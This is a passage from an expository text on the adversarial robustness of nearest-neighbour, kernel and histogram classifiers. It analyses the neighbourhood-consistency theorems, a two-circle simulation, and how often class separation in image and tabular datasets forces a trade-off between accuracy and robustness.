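Adversarial pruning requires choosing a radius r before training. The neighbourhood-preserving classifier g\* does not depend on r, and Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that ordinary k-NN on unpruned data approaches it as long as k grows fast enough. They also work out how fast k has to grow.

### Regions shrunk by a factor κ

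Like r-consistency, convergence to g\* needs some slack, which Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri provide by shrinking the regions V_x. For a factor κ between 0 and 1 and an input with η(x) > 1/2, the shrunken region is

V_x^κ = all x′ with d(x, x′) < κ × (distance from x′ to the points of the support with η ≤ 1/2).

Inputs with η(x) < 1/2 have the mirror-image region, and the region of a tied input again contains only that input. A rule is *neighbourhood-consistent* if, for every distribution and any ε, δ and κ between 0 and 1, there is a sample size N such that, with N or more examples, the rule has probability at least 1 − δ of producing a classifier whose astuteness over the regions V_x^κ is within ε of the Bayes accuracy.

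If the nearest point of the other class is at distance D, the region extends κD/(1 + κ) straight towards it. At the left edge of cluster C, where D = 3.8, the region extends 1.27 for κ = 0.5 and 1.8 for κ = 0.9, approaching D/2 = 1.9 as κ approaches 1.

The slack is proportional to the gap, whereas the slack γ in r-consistency is the same length everywhere. At κ = 0.9, the boundary between A and B can lie anywhere from 1.095 to 1.105, and the one between B and C anywhere from 4.0 to 4.2. With 1,000 examples from the three clusters, the 1-NN boundary between A and B misses 1.1 by about 0.002 on average, so it usually falls within the range allowed at κ = 0.9.

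### How fast k has to grow

Setting k = 1 is enough for the clusters because their labels are clean. With noisy labels, robustness vanishes in the limit if k stays fixed. To prove this, Wang and colleagues pick many small, separate balls close to an input, each containing at least k examples. If 30% of labels are negative and k = 3, all three labels in a group are negative 2.7% of the time, and there is a 94% chance that this happens in at least one of 100 separate groups. More data means more groups in the same space, so the nearest misclassified region keeps getting closer to the input.

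The proposed remedy, k of order √(dn log n), comes from a bound that allows the same error in every ball, whether the ball contains a hundred examples or half the data. For a million examples in one dimension, k is about 3,700. This bound is loose for small balls, because the number of positive labels among k examples typically fluctuates by only about √k.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri need much less. They prove that k-NN is neighbourhood-consistent if

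k/log n → ∞ and k/n → 0.

To see where log n comes from, suppose a million examples are spread uniformly over [0, 1], and 30% of the labels are wrong in a stretch of length 0.1, which contains about 100,000 examples. On a line, any k consecutive examples are the k nearest neighbours of some point among them, so each such group determines the predicted label at some point.

| k | Chance that a group's vote is wrong | Separate groups | Wrong groups expected |
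|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 14 | 3.1% | about 7,100 | about 220 |
| 50 | 0.09% | 2,000 | about 2 |
| 200 | about one in a billion | 500 | practically none |

Ties count as right. At k = 14, which is roughly log n, there is a wrong patch about every 0.0005, and an attacker can reach one from anywhere in the stretch, yet accuracy drops only from 70% to about 69%. Overlapping groups vote too, so the last column is a lower bound, but at k = 200 the chance that even one of the 100,000 overlapping groups is wrong is only about one in 10,000.

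The chance of a wrong vote falls roughly like exp(−0.087k) here, so the wrong patches disappear in the limit if k stays above about 11.5 log n. No fixed multiple of log n is always enough, because the multiple needed depends on the noise, which can be arbitrarily close to 50%.

That happens in the uniform example with η(x) = x. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that k-NN with k ≤ C log n isn't neighbourhood-consistent there, however large the constant C. Even with k = 100 log n, wrong patches keep appearing up to about 0.07 from the boundary at 1/2, however large n gets. They show that, for a small enough Δ, the interval from 1/2 − Δ to 1/2 − 3Δ/4 contains a wrong patch at least half the time. At κ = 1/2, the region of every input in the left half of that interval covers the whole interval, so one patch spoils a fixed share of the inputs, Δ/8.

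So k has to grow faster than log n, but any margin is enough. The common choice k = √n meets this condition, so this kind of robustness needs no more neighbours than people often use for accuracy. The newer proof also works with Wang and colleagues' balls of radius r in place of V_x^κ, so k needn't be as large as they required.

The threshold is old. Devroye and Wagner (1977), in *The Strong Uniform Consistency of Nearest Neighbor Density Estimates*, proved that the same two conditions on k make nearest-neighbour estimates of a uniformly continuous density accurate at all points at once. Devroye, Gyorfi and colleagues (1994) also used the condition k/log n → ∞ in *On the Strong Universal Consistency of Nearest Neighbor Regression Function Estimates*, but to ensure that the average error goes to zero with probability one.

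### Four conditions for any voting rule

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri derive the k-NN result from a theorem about weight functions in general, Theorem 11. It uses two quantities.

The *probability radius* r_p(x) is the radius of the smallest ball around x that has probability at least p. For p = 0.01 in the three-cluster example, it is 0.01 in the middle of B, 0.11 at the boundary between A and B, and 1.91 at the boundary between B and C.

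The *splitting number* T counts the different groups of training examples whose votes must be correct. Each choice of a point x, a distance and a minimum weight defines a group, which consists of the examples within that distance of x that have at least that weight at x.

With three examples on a line, at 0, 1 and 3, and either k-NN or a kernel that decreases with distance, each group consists of the examples inside some interval. The seven possible groups are the empty group, the three single examples, {0, 1}, {1, 3} and all three. The group {0, 3} is impossible because any interval that contains 0 and 3 also contains 1. With n examples on a line, T is n(n + 1)/2 + 1. For a million examples, T is about 5 × 10¹¹ and its natural logarithm is about 27. In d dimensions, T is at most of order n^(d+2) for decreasing kernels and n^(d+3) for k-NN, so log T grows no faster than a multiple of log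 n.

A voting rule is neighbourhood-consistent on a distribution if one can find whole numbers tₙ such that, as n grows:

1. the rule is consistent in the ordinary sense;
2. for every p between 0 and 1, the expected value of the largest total weight, over all points x, on examples farther than r_p(x) from x goes to zero;
3. the expected value of tₙ times the largest weight of any single example at any point goes to zero;
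4. the expected value of (log T)/tₙ goes to zero.

Condition 2 resembles the locality condition for r-separated data, but it replaces the fixed distances with r_p(x), so votes can count from further away in a wide gap than in a narrow one.

The threshold tₙ separates groups with enough examples to give a reliable average label from groups with too little weight to change the result. Suppose η exceeds 1/2 + Δ at every example in a group, so that the expected average label exceeds 2Δ. If the group has more than tₙ examples, the observed average falls below Δ with probability at most exp(−tₙΔ²/2). There are at most T groups, and condition 4 keeps T times this probability small, so with high probability the observed average is at least Δ in every large group. The proof shows that these groups then contribute at least 4Δ/5 to the vote. The tₙ heaviest examples can subtract at most Δ/5 by condition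 3, and the distant examples can subtract at most another Δ/5 by condition 2, so the total stays positive.

For k-NN, every neighbour has weight 1/k, so condition 3 requires tₙ/k → 0 and condition 4 requires (log n)/tₙ → 0. Both can hold only if k grows faster than log n, in which case tₙ = √(dk log n) satisfies them.

The inequalities in this proof are too loose to guide the choice of k. In the stretch with 30% noise, where Δ is 0.2, they require about 37,000 neighbours to guarantee success with 95% probability, whereas the direct count above showed that 200 were plenty.

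### Kernels and histograms

For kernel votes the theorem leads to four requirements:

1. K is decreasing and has a finite integral over the whole space;
2. h → 0 and nhᵈ → ∞;
3. K(ct)/K(t) → 0 as t grows, for every c > 1;
4. (n/log n) × K(t/h) → ∞ as n grows, for every t ≥ 0.

The first two are the usual ones for accuracy, and the third is the fast decay that r-consistency also needed. The fourth limits how quickly the bandwidth can shrink, and it is severe. With K(t) = exp(−t), h has to shrink more slowly than 1/log n, and with a Gaussian kernel more slowly than 1/√(log n). The bandwidth 1/(10√(log n)) satisfies it for the exponential kernel. That is 0.027 for a million examples, and halving it takes 10²⁴ examples. (The proof also assumes that all the regions fit inside one bounded set, which Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri add for convenience.)

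Some of this caution is necessary. Suppose labels are noisy and, around some point inside a class, the density at distance u is proportional to exp(−1/u). The few examples closest to that point are then roughly 1/(log n)² apart. With an exponential kernel and h = n^(−1/3), the prediction at each of these examples depends almost entirely on that example's own label for large enough n, even if the label is wrong. k-NN handles sparse data better because it always uses k examples.

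Histograms fail because of empty cells, as they did for r-consistency. In the three-cluster example, the empty cells between B and C get the default label −1, right up to the edge of C.

An input's shrunken region crosses the edge of its cluster if the input's distance from that edge is less than κ times the edge's distance from the other class. For the left edge of C and κ = 0.5, this threshold is 1.9, and C is only 1 wide, so the rule isn't astute anywhere in C. In A it fails within 0.1 of the right edge and, because the space to the left of the data also gets −1, within 0.6 of the left edge. Astuteness over the regions V_x^κ therefore tends to 0.56, although accuracy tends to 1. Even at κ = 0.1, astuteness only reaches 0.71. Larger votes within each cell don't help, and a default of +1 would make the rule fail on 70% of B instead.

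### The two-circle experiment

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested two kernel votes on the two circles described earlier. The large circle has 70% of the data and the small one 30%. With 20% label noise, the best possible score is 0.8. (Their appendix gives 0.2 at one point as the probability that a label agrees with the Bayes classifier, but its own list of cases uses 0.8.)

| | Kernel K(t) | Bandwidth h |
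|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(−t) | 1/(10√(log n)) |
| Polynomial | 1/(1 + t²) | 1/(10n^(1/3)) |

For each test point, they checked the predictions on a grid with spacing 0.01 across V_x^κ, and covered the space between grid points using a bound on how steeply the vote can change. They did this for κ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, with three trials of 20 test points each.

With the exponential kernel, astuteness approached 0.8 for all three values of κ, more slowly for the larger ones. With the polynomial kernel, accuracy seemed to converge but astuteness didn't, and astuteness was lower for larger κ. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri chose this kernel because it violates requirement 3, and they read the result as confirming the theory.

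With 60 test points, a score of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.05, which is small enough to distinguish it from 0.5 but not from 0.75. The test also requires much less reach than g\* has. At the point (−1, 0), the test with κ = 0.5 requires a reach of 0.43 towards the small circle, while g\* has a reach of 0.65.

The polynomial kernel's failure is hard to interpret. The kernel violates requirement 1 as well, since its integral over the plane is infinite. (The classifier is still accurate because the data lie on curves, and the kernel's integral along a line is finite.) The kernel's bandwidth also shrinks much faster than the exponential kernel's, so the experiment changes two things at once.

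We can work out where the polynomial kernel ends up with unlimited data. Away from the circles, the weights again become proportional to one over the squared distance. Averaging this around each circle shows that a point between the circles, at distance a from the origin and b from (0.5, 0), gets the label +1 if

0.7/(1 − a²) > 0.3/(b² − 0.04).

To the left of the small circle, this boundary crosses the horizontal axis at −0.17, whereas the boundary of g\* crosses it at −0.35, so the rule misses g\*. But it breaks the requirement only for κ above about 0.58. At all three values in the experiment, the polynomial kernel would also reach 0.8 eventually.

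Its poor scores must therefore come from the limited sample or the checking method. With 1,000 examples the bandwidth is 0.01, and only about two examples on the large circle lie within one bandwidth of any point on it, so a mislabelled example can easily decide the vote. A small bandwidth also lets the vote change very steeply, so a grid spacing of 0.01 may be too coarse to verify even a robust classifier. The experiment supports the positive result for the exponential kernel at moderate κ. The calculation above shows that requirement 3 matters, but the experiment isn't evidence of this.

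### Sample sizes and rates

Ordinary k-NN needs neither pruning nor a choice of r, but where classes are close it converges to the lower astuteness of g\*.

It is also hard to tell how close a trained classifier is to the neighbourhood-preserving classifier. The regions V_x depend on the support and on where η crosses 1/2, neither of which is known during training. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri could approximate the regions in their simulation only because they had designed the distribution. On real data, we can't directly measure the score that the theorem guarantees.

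The theorem also does not bound the number of examples needed. This number can be large, as with the stray cluster next to C, which holds 0.001 of the data. k-NN labels the cluster correctly only when the cluster supplies more than half of the k votes, which means 0.001n > k/2. With k = √n, this requires more than 250,000 examples. Until then, the boundary stays near 4.1 instead of 5.95. A smaller stray cluster would require even more examples.

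Rates are possible for restricted classes of distributions, and existing work comes close. Jiang (2017), in *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression*, bounds the error of a k-NN average at every point of the support at once. If k is at least of order log n, the error is at most of order

(change in the true function within distance (k/n)^(1/d)) + √((log n)/k).

The bound assumes that the density is bounded away from zero and that the support isn't arbitrarily thin anywhere. It also assumes that the noise has the same distribution everywhere. The distribution of label noise varies, but the noise is bounded, so the argument should carry over. If the data lie on a smooth lower-dimensional surface, d is the dimension of that surface.

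For η(x) = x this does give a rate. When k is of order n^(2/3), the error is smallest, about n^(−1/3) up to logarithmic factors, and k-NN gives wrong labels only within about that distance of 1/2. But the constants are large. With a million examples and 95% confidence, the theorem requires at least 68,000 neighbours, and then guarantees the right label only at points more than about 0.15 from 1/2.

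Jiang's bound doesn't cover the gaps between classes, where there is no true η to compare the vote with. These gaps are the only places where g\* adds anything to the Bayes classifier. The newest rates, from Zhang and colleagues, don't cover them either. Zhang and colleagues assume that data fill the whole cube and that the attacker has a single fixed radius r, and they leave more general sets of perturbations to future work.

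One way to get a rate is fairly clear. If a learner recovers the positive and negative parts of the support to within a distance e, then each of the two distances that g\* compares changes by at most e. Jiang proves a recovery guarantee of this kind for the region where a function exceeds a given level. If the function crosses that level with a nonzero slope, the error is of order n^(−1/(2+d)), again up to logarithmic factors. For a million examples, that is about 0.03 in two dimensions and 0.3 in ten, ignoring constants. In ten dimensions, such a guarantee would be of little use for gaps as narrow as the one between A and B.

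## How often real data put the targets in conflict

If all inputs with different Bayes labels are more than 2r apart, g\* is r-optimal and the targets do not conflict. Whether real data meet this condition depends on the kind of data, the distance metric and r.

### Image classes at the usual attack sizes

In 2020, Yang and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are in four image data sets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs into nine classes. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label.

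| Data set | Usual r | 2r | Smallest distance, training | Average distance, training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.990 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.479 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.264 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.492 | 0.224 |

In each dataset, the smallest distance between examples with different labels is above 2r, so adversarial pruning at the usual radius would delete nothing. Under larger attacks, CIFAR-10 stays separated up to a radius of about 27/255, but SVHN only up to about 12/255. On MNIST the limit is about 0.37, just below the 0.4 at which Tramèr and colleagues found that people relabelled the altered digits.

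These figures leave out a few images. From SVHN, Yang and colleagues excluded three of the 73,257 training images. Two were copies of the same picture, labelled 1 and 5, and the third had a clearly wrong label. From Restricted ImageNet, they excluded three photographs that each appear twice, once labelled cat and once labelled dog, and two very noisy images.

The full ImageNet-1k, with 1,000 narrower classes, isn't separated at any radius, because some identical images have different labels. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found 5,836 training images with an exact copy elsewhere in the training set, 5,724 of them in groups with conflicting labels. (They give 5,724 as the number of groups, but 5,836 images can't form that many.) In addition, 797 of the 50,000 validation images have a copy in the training set with a different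 label. Smaller audits found the same problem. *CÆNL* (2026) reports 51 duplicate pairs in an image training set, 43 with conflicting labels, and *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) found 19 programs that one benchmark lists as both malicious and harmless.

The targets conflict when two points with different labels are close but not identical, but Kisel and colleagues found that near-duplicates mostly share a label. Exact copies with different labels don't cause a conflict. No classifier can get both right even without an attack, so they lower the Bayes accuracy as well as the best astuteness.

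The classes in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets are also separated under straight-line distance. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, bounded the lowest error that any classifier could have on these sets under attack. They extended the conflict graph used for pruning so that three or more images with different labels also conflict if the attacker can move them all to one point. At an attack size of 2, the lowest possible error is zero on both sets. The best provably robust networks at the time had errors of 44% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10.

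### Separate samples from touching classes

All of these measurements describe finite sets of images, and a sample can be separated even when the distribution isn't. Suppose negative inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and positive inputs are uniform on [1, 2], so the classes touch at 1. If we draw ten points from each class, the closest point in each is on average 1/11 from the boundary, so the average gap between the classes is about 0.18. In about 72% of such samples the gap is more than 0.1, and anyone who measured it would conclude that astuteness 1 is possible at r = 0.05, although the true maximum is 0.95. With 1,000 points per class, the average gap shrinks to 0.002 and this mistake becomes unlikely.

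In higher dimensions, a sample can still easily miss contact at scale r. To detect contact wherever it occurs, the sample needs points in practically every ball of radius r. Morris and colleagues estimate that this takes about log(1/r)/rᵈ examples in d dimensions. At r = 0.1, that is 230 examples in two dimensions and 23 billion in ten. MNIST images lie in a 784-dimensional space, with one dimension per pixel, although digits fill only a small part of it.

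Yang and colleagues acknowledge the gap between sample and distribution, but reply that the test images are also far from differently labelled training images, so close pairs must be rare. Their own control experiment weakens this reply. When they gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distance fell to 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 between test and training images, while the average training distance fell only from 0.479 to 0.476. Both minima are still above 0.062, so CIFAR-10 passes the test even with random labels, which no classifier could predict for new images better than chance. MNIST with random labels also passes. The randomly labelled datasets pass because two different images nearly always differ a lot in at least one pixel, whatever they show.

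Human vision is better evidence, because people hardly notice changes of 8/255. If a classifier labelled images as people do, its astuteness would be almost as high as its accuracy. So the best possible astuteness on CIFAR-10 is not far below human accuracy, and an r-optimal classifier can't lose much accuracy either. If this is right, Zhang and Sun's estimated ceiling of 67.49% is too low.

Robust training lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10, probably because robustness generalises poorly. In the 2020 experiments, adversarial training gave 93% accuracy under attack on training images and 44% on test images. When Yang and colleagues gave a network of the same design access to the test set, it reached 99.99% under attack. This shows that the network can represent a robust classifier, but not that it can learn one without that access. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that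 the gap can be unavoidable. For any sample size, there are distributions on which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but one that is both accurate and robust is impossible to learn. In the paper's construction, one feature reveals the label, but a small attack can erase that feature.

Measured class separation is therefore a poor guide to training. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 at less than a fifth of the radius that the class distances allow. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to its own class.

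### Tabular and noisy data

Conflicts are much more common in tabular data, where each example is a list of measurements. In their paper on adversarial pruning, Yang and colleagues report how many training examples remain after pruning at three radii. At r = 0.1, the attacker can change every feature by up to a tenth of its range. The last three rows of the table are the image classes with 25 features.

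| Data set | Training examples | Deleted at r = 0.1 | Deleted at r = 0.3 | Deleted at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 490 | 1% | 7% | 13% |
| Cancer | 483 | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Forest cover | 2,000 | 5% | 29% | 31% |
| Diabetes | 568 | 6% | 33% | 35% |
| Fourclass | 662 | 16% | 32% | 33% |
| Half-moons | 2,000 | 15% | 43% | 50% |
| T-shirts and shirts | 12,000 | 4% | 39% | 50% |
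| Dresses and sandals | 12,000 | 0.01% | 13% | 32% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 0.02% | 14% | 48% |

The share of data deleted overstates the conflict between the targets, because noisy labels also force deletions. This happens even when one constant classifier meets both targets, as it does if η = 0.9 everywhere.

Accuracy after pruning helps to tell noise from a conflict between targets. On T-shirts and shirts, pruning at r = 0.1 raised the accuracy of 1-NN from 80% to 82%, so the deleted images were probably mostly noise, though with 200 test examples the gain could also be luck. On Fourclass, 1-NN classifies every test example correctly before pruning, so the labels are clean or nearly so, but the classes lie close together. Pruning lowers accuracy to 96% at r = 0.1 and 75% at r = 0.3, which is the same conflict as in the three-cluster problem.

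Pruning at r = 0.5 can remove whole classes. Yang and colleagues report no robustness score for 1-NN on the Fourclass, half-moons, and T-shirt-versus-shirt datasets, because the pruned classifier either gave every input the same label or correctly labelled less than half of the training set.

The share of digits that pruning deletes depends on how distance is measured. In raw pixels, no two digits with different labels are closer than 0.737, so pruning at r = 0.3 would delete none of them. After the reduction to 25 features, pruning at the same radius deletes 14% of the ones and sevens.

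### Concentrated data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, look for a property of the distribution itself that decides whether a robust classifier exists. They call a class concentrated if some set contains at least 1 − δ of its probability but has a volume of at most

C × exp(−nε),

where n is the number of dimensions and ε the attack radius. If any classifier has astuteness of at least 1 − δ at radius ε, at least one class must be concentrated, with C equal to the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. If K classes are equally common, all of them must be, with Kδ in place of δ and C equal to the largest such volume.

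The proof uses the fact that robust inputs lie at least ε inside the region that shares their label. In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface. Shrinking a ball's radius from 1 to 0.9 leaves 81% of its area in two dimensions, but only about 10⁻³⁶ of its volume in 784.

Concentration isn't sufficient, since all the classes might concentrate on the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore define strong concentration, which requires each class to have a set that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, with at most γ of its probability within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Some classifier then has astuteness of at least 1 − δ − γ. Despite the name, this guarantee holds even for large sets if they are far enough apart, so the condition amounts to r-separation with some exceptions allowed. It also limits how much accuracy the r-optimal classifier can lose,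 because that classifier's accuracy is at least 1 − δ − γ as well.

The astuteness of g\* has no such lower bound, as we can see by working out the numbers for one of their examples. Inputs lie on the surface of a sphere. Half are positive, with distances from a fixed point spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other half are negative and uniform over the rest of the surface. The classes touch, so g\* is the Bayes classifier and has its boundary at 0.1. An attacker with a reach of 0.05 can push half of the positives across, which leaves an astuteness of 0.75. A boundary at 0.15 protects every positive input. It exposes only the negatives within 0.2 of the point, and on a sphere in ten dimensions fewer than one in ten million negatives are that close. The r-optimal classifier therefore gains 25 points of astuteness with almost no loss of accuracy.

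A robust classifier needs little concentration if one class dominates, as Pal and colleagues note, because a constant answer is then already astute.

Checking these conditions is hard in general. *Concave Certificates* (2026) gives an exact version for a finite training set, but finding the required sets is NP-hard. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) derives conditions that are testable when each class follows a normal distribution.

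### Where the choice of target matters

For photographs and digits at the usual radii, the choice between the r-optimal classifier and g\* should make little difference to accuracy. It mainly affects protection against attacks larger than planned. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255 (about 0.031), an r-optimal classifier only has to withstand changes up to that radius, whereas a nearest-neighbour rule using the same pixel distance withstands changes of almost 0.106 around every training image.

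The choice of target matters most when the data have few features, the classes lie close together and the attacker can change features by a sizeable part of their range. On Fourclass at r = 0.3, the choice makes a difference of 25 points of accuracy. Noisy data can also force a choice between targets. On the diabetes data at r = 0.3, pruning lowers 3-NN's accuracy by 10 points and leaves it, like 1-NN, no better than a classifier that always predicts the same class.

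Anyone with a data set can check for a conflict by pruning it at the intended radius and comparing accuracy on held-out data before and after. A clear drop means that the targets conflict. If the data have two or three features and thousands of rows, the absence of a drop is fairly good evidence that the targets agree. It is weak evidence on raw pixels, because pruning would remove no images even from a randomly labelled CIFAR-10.
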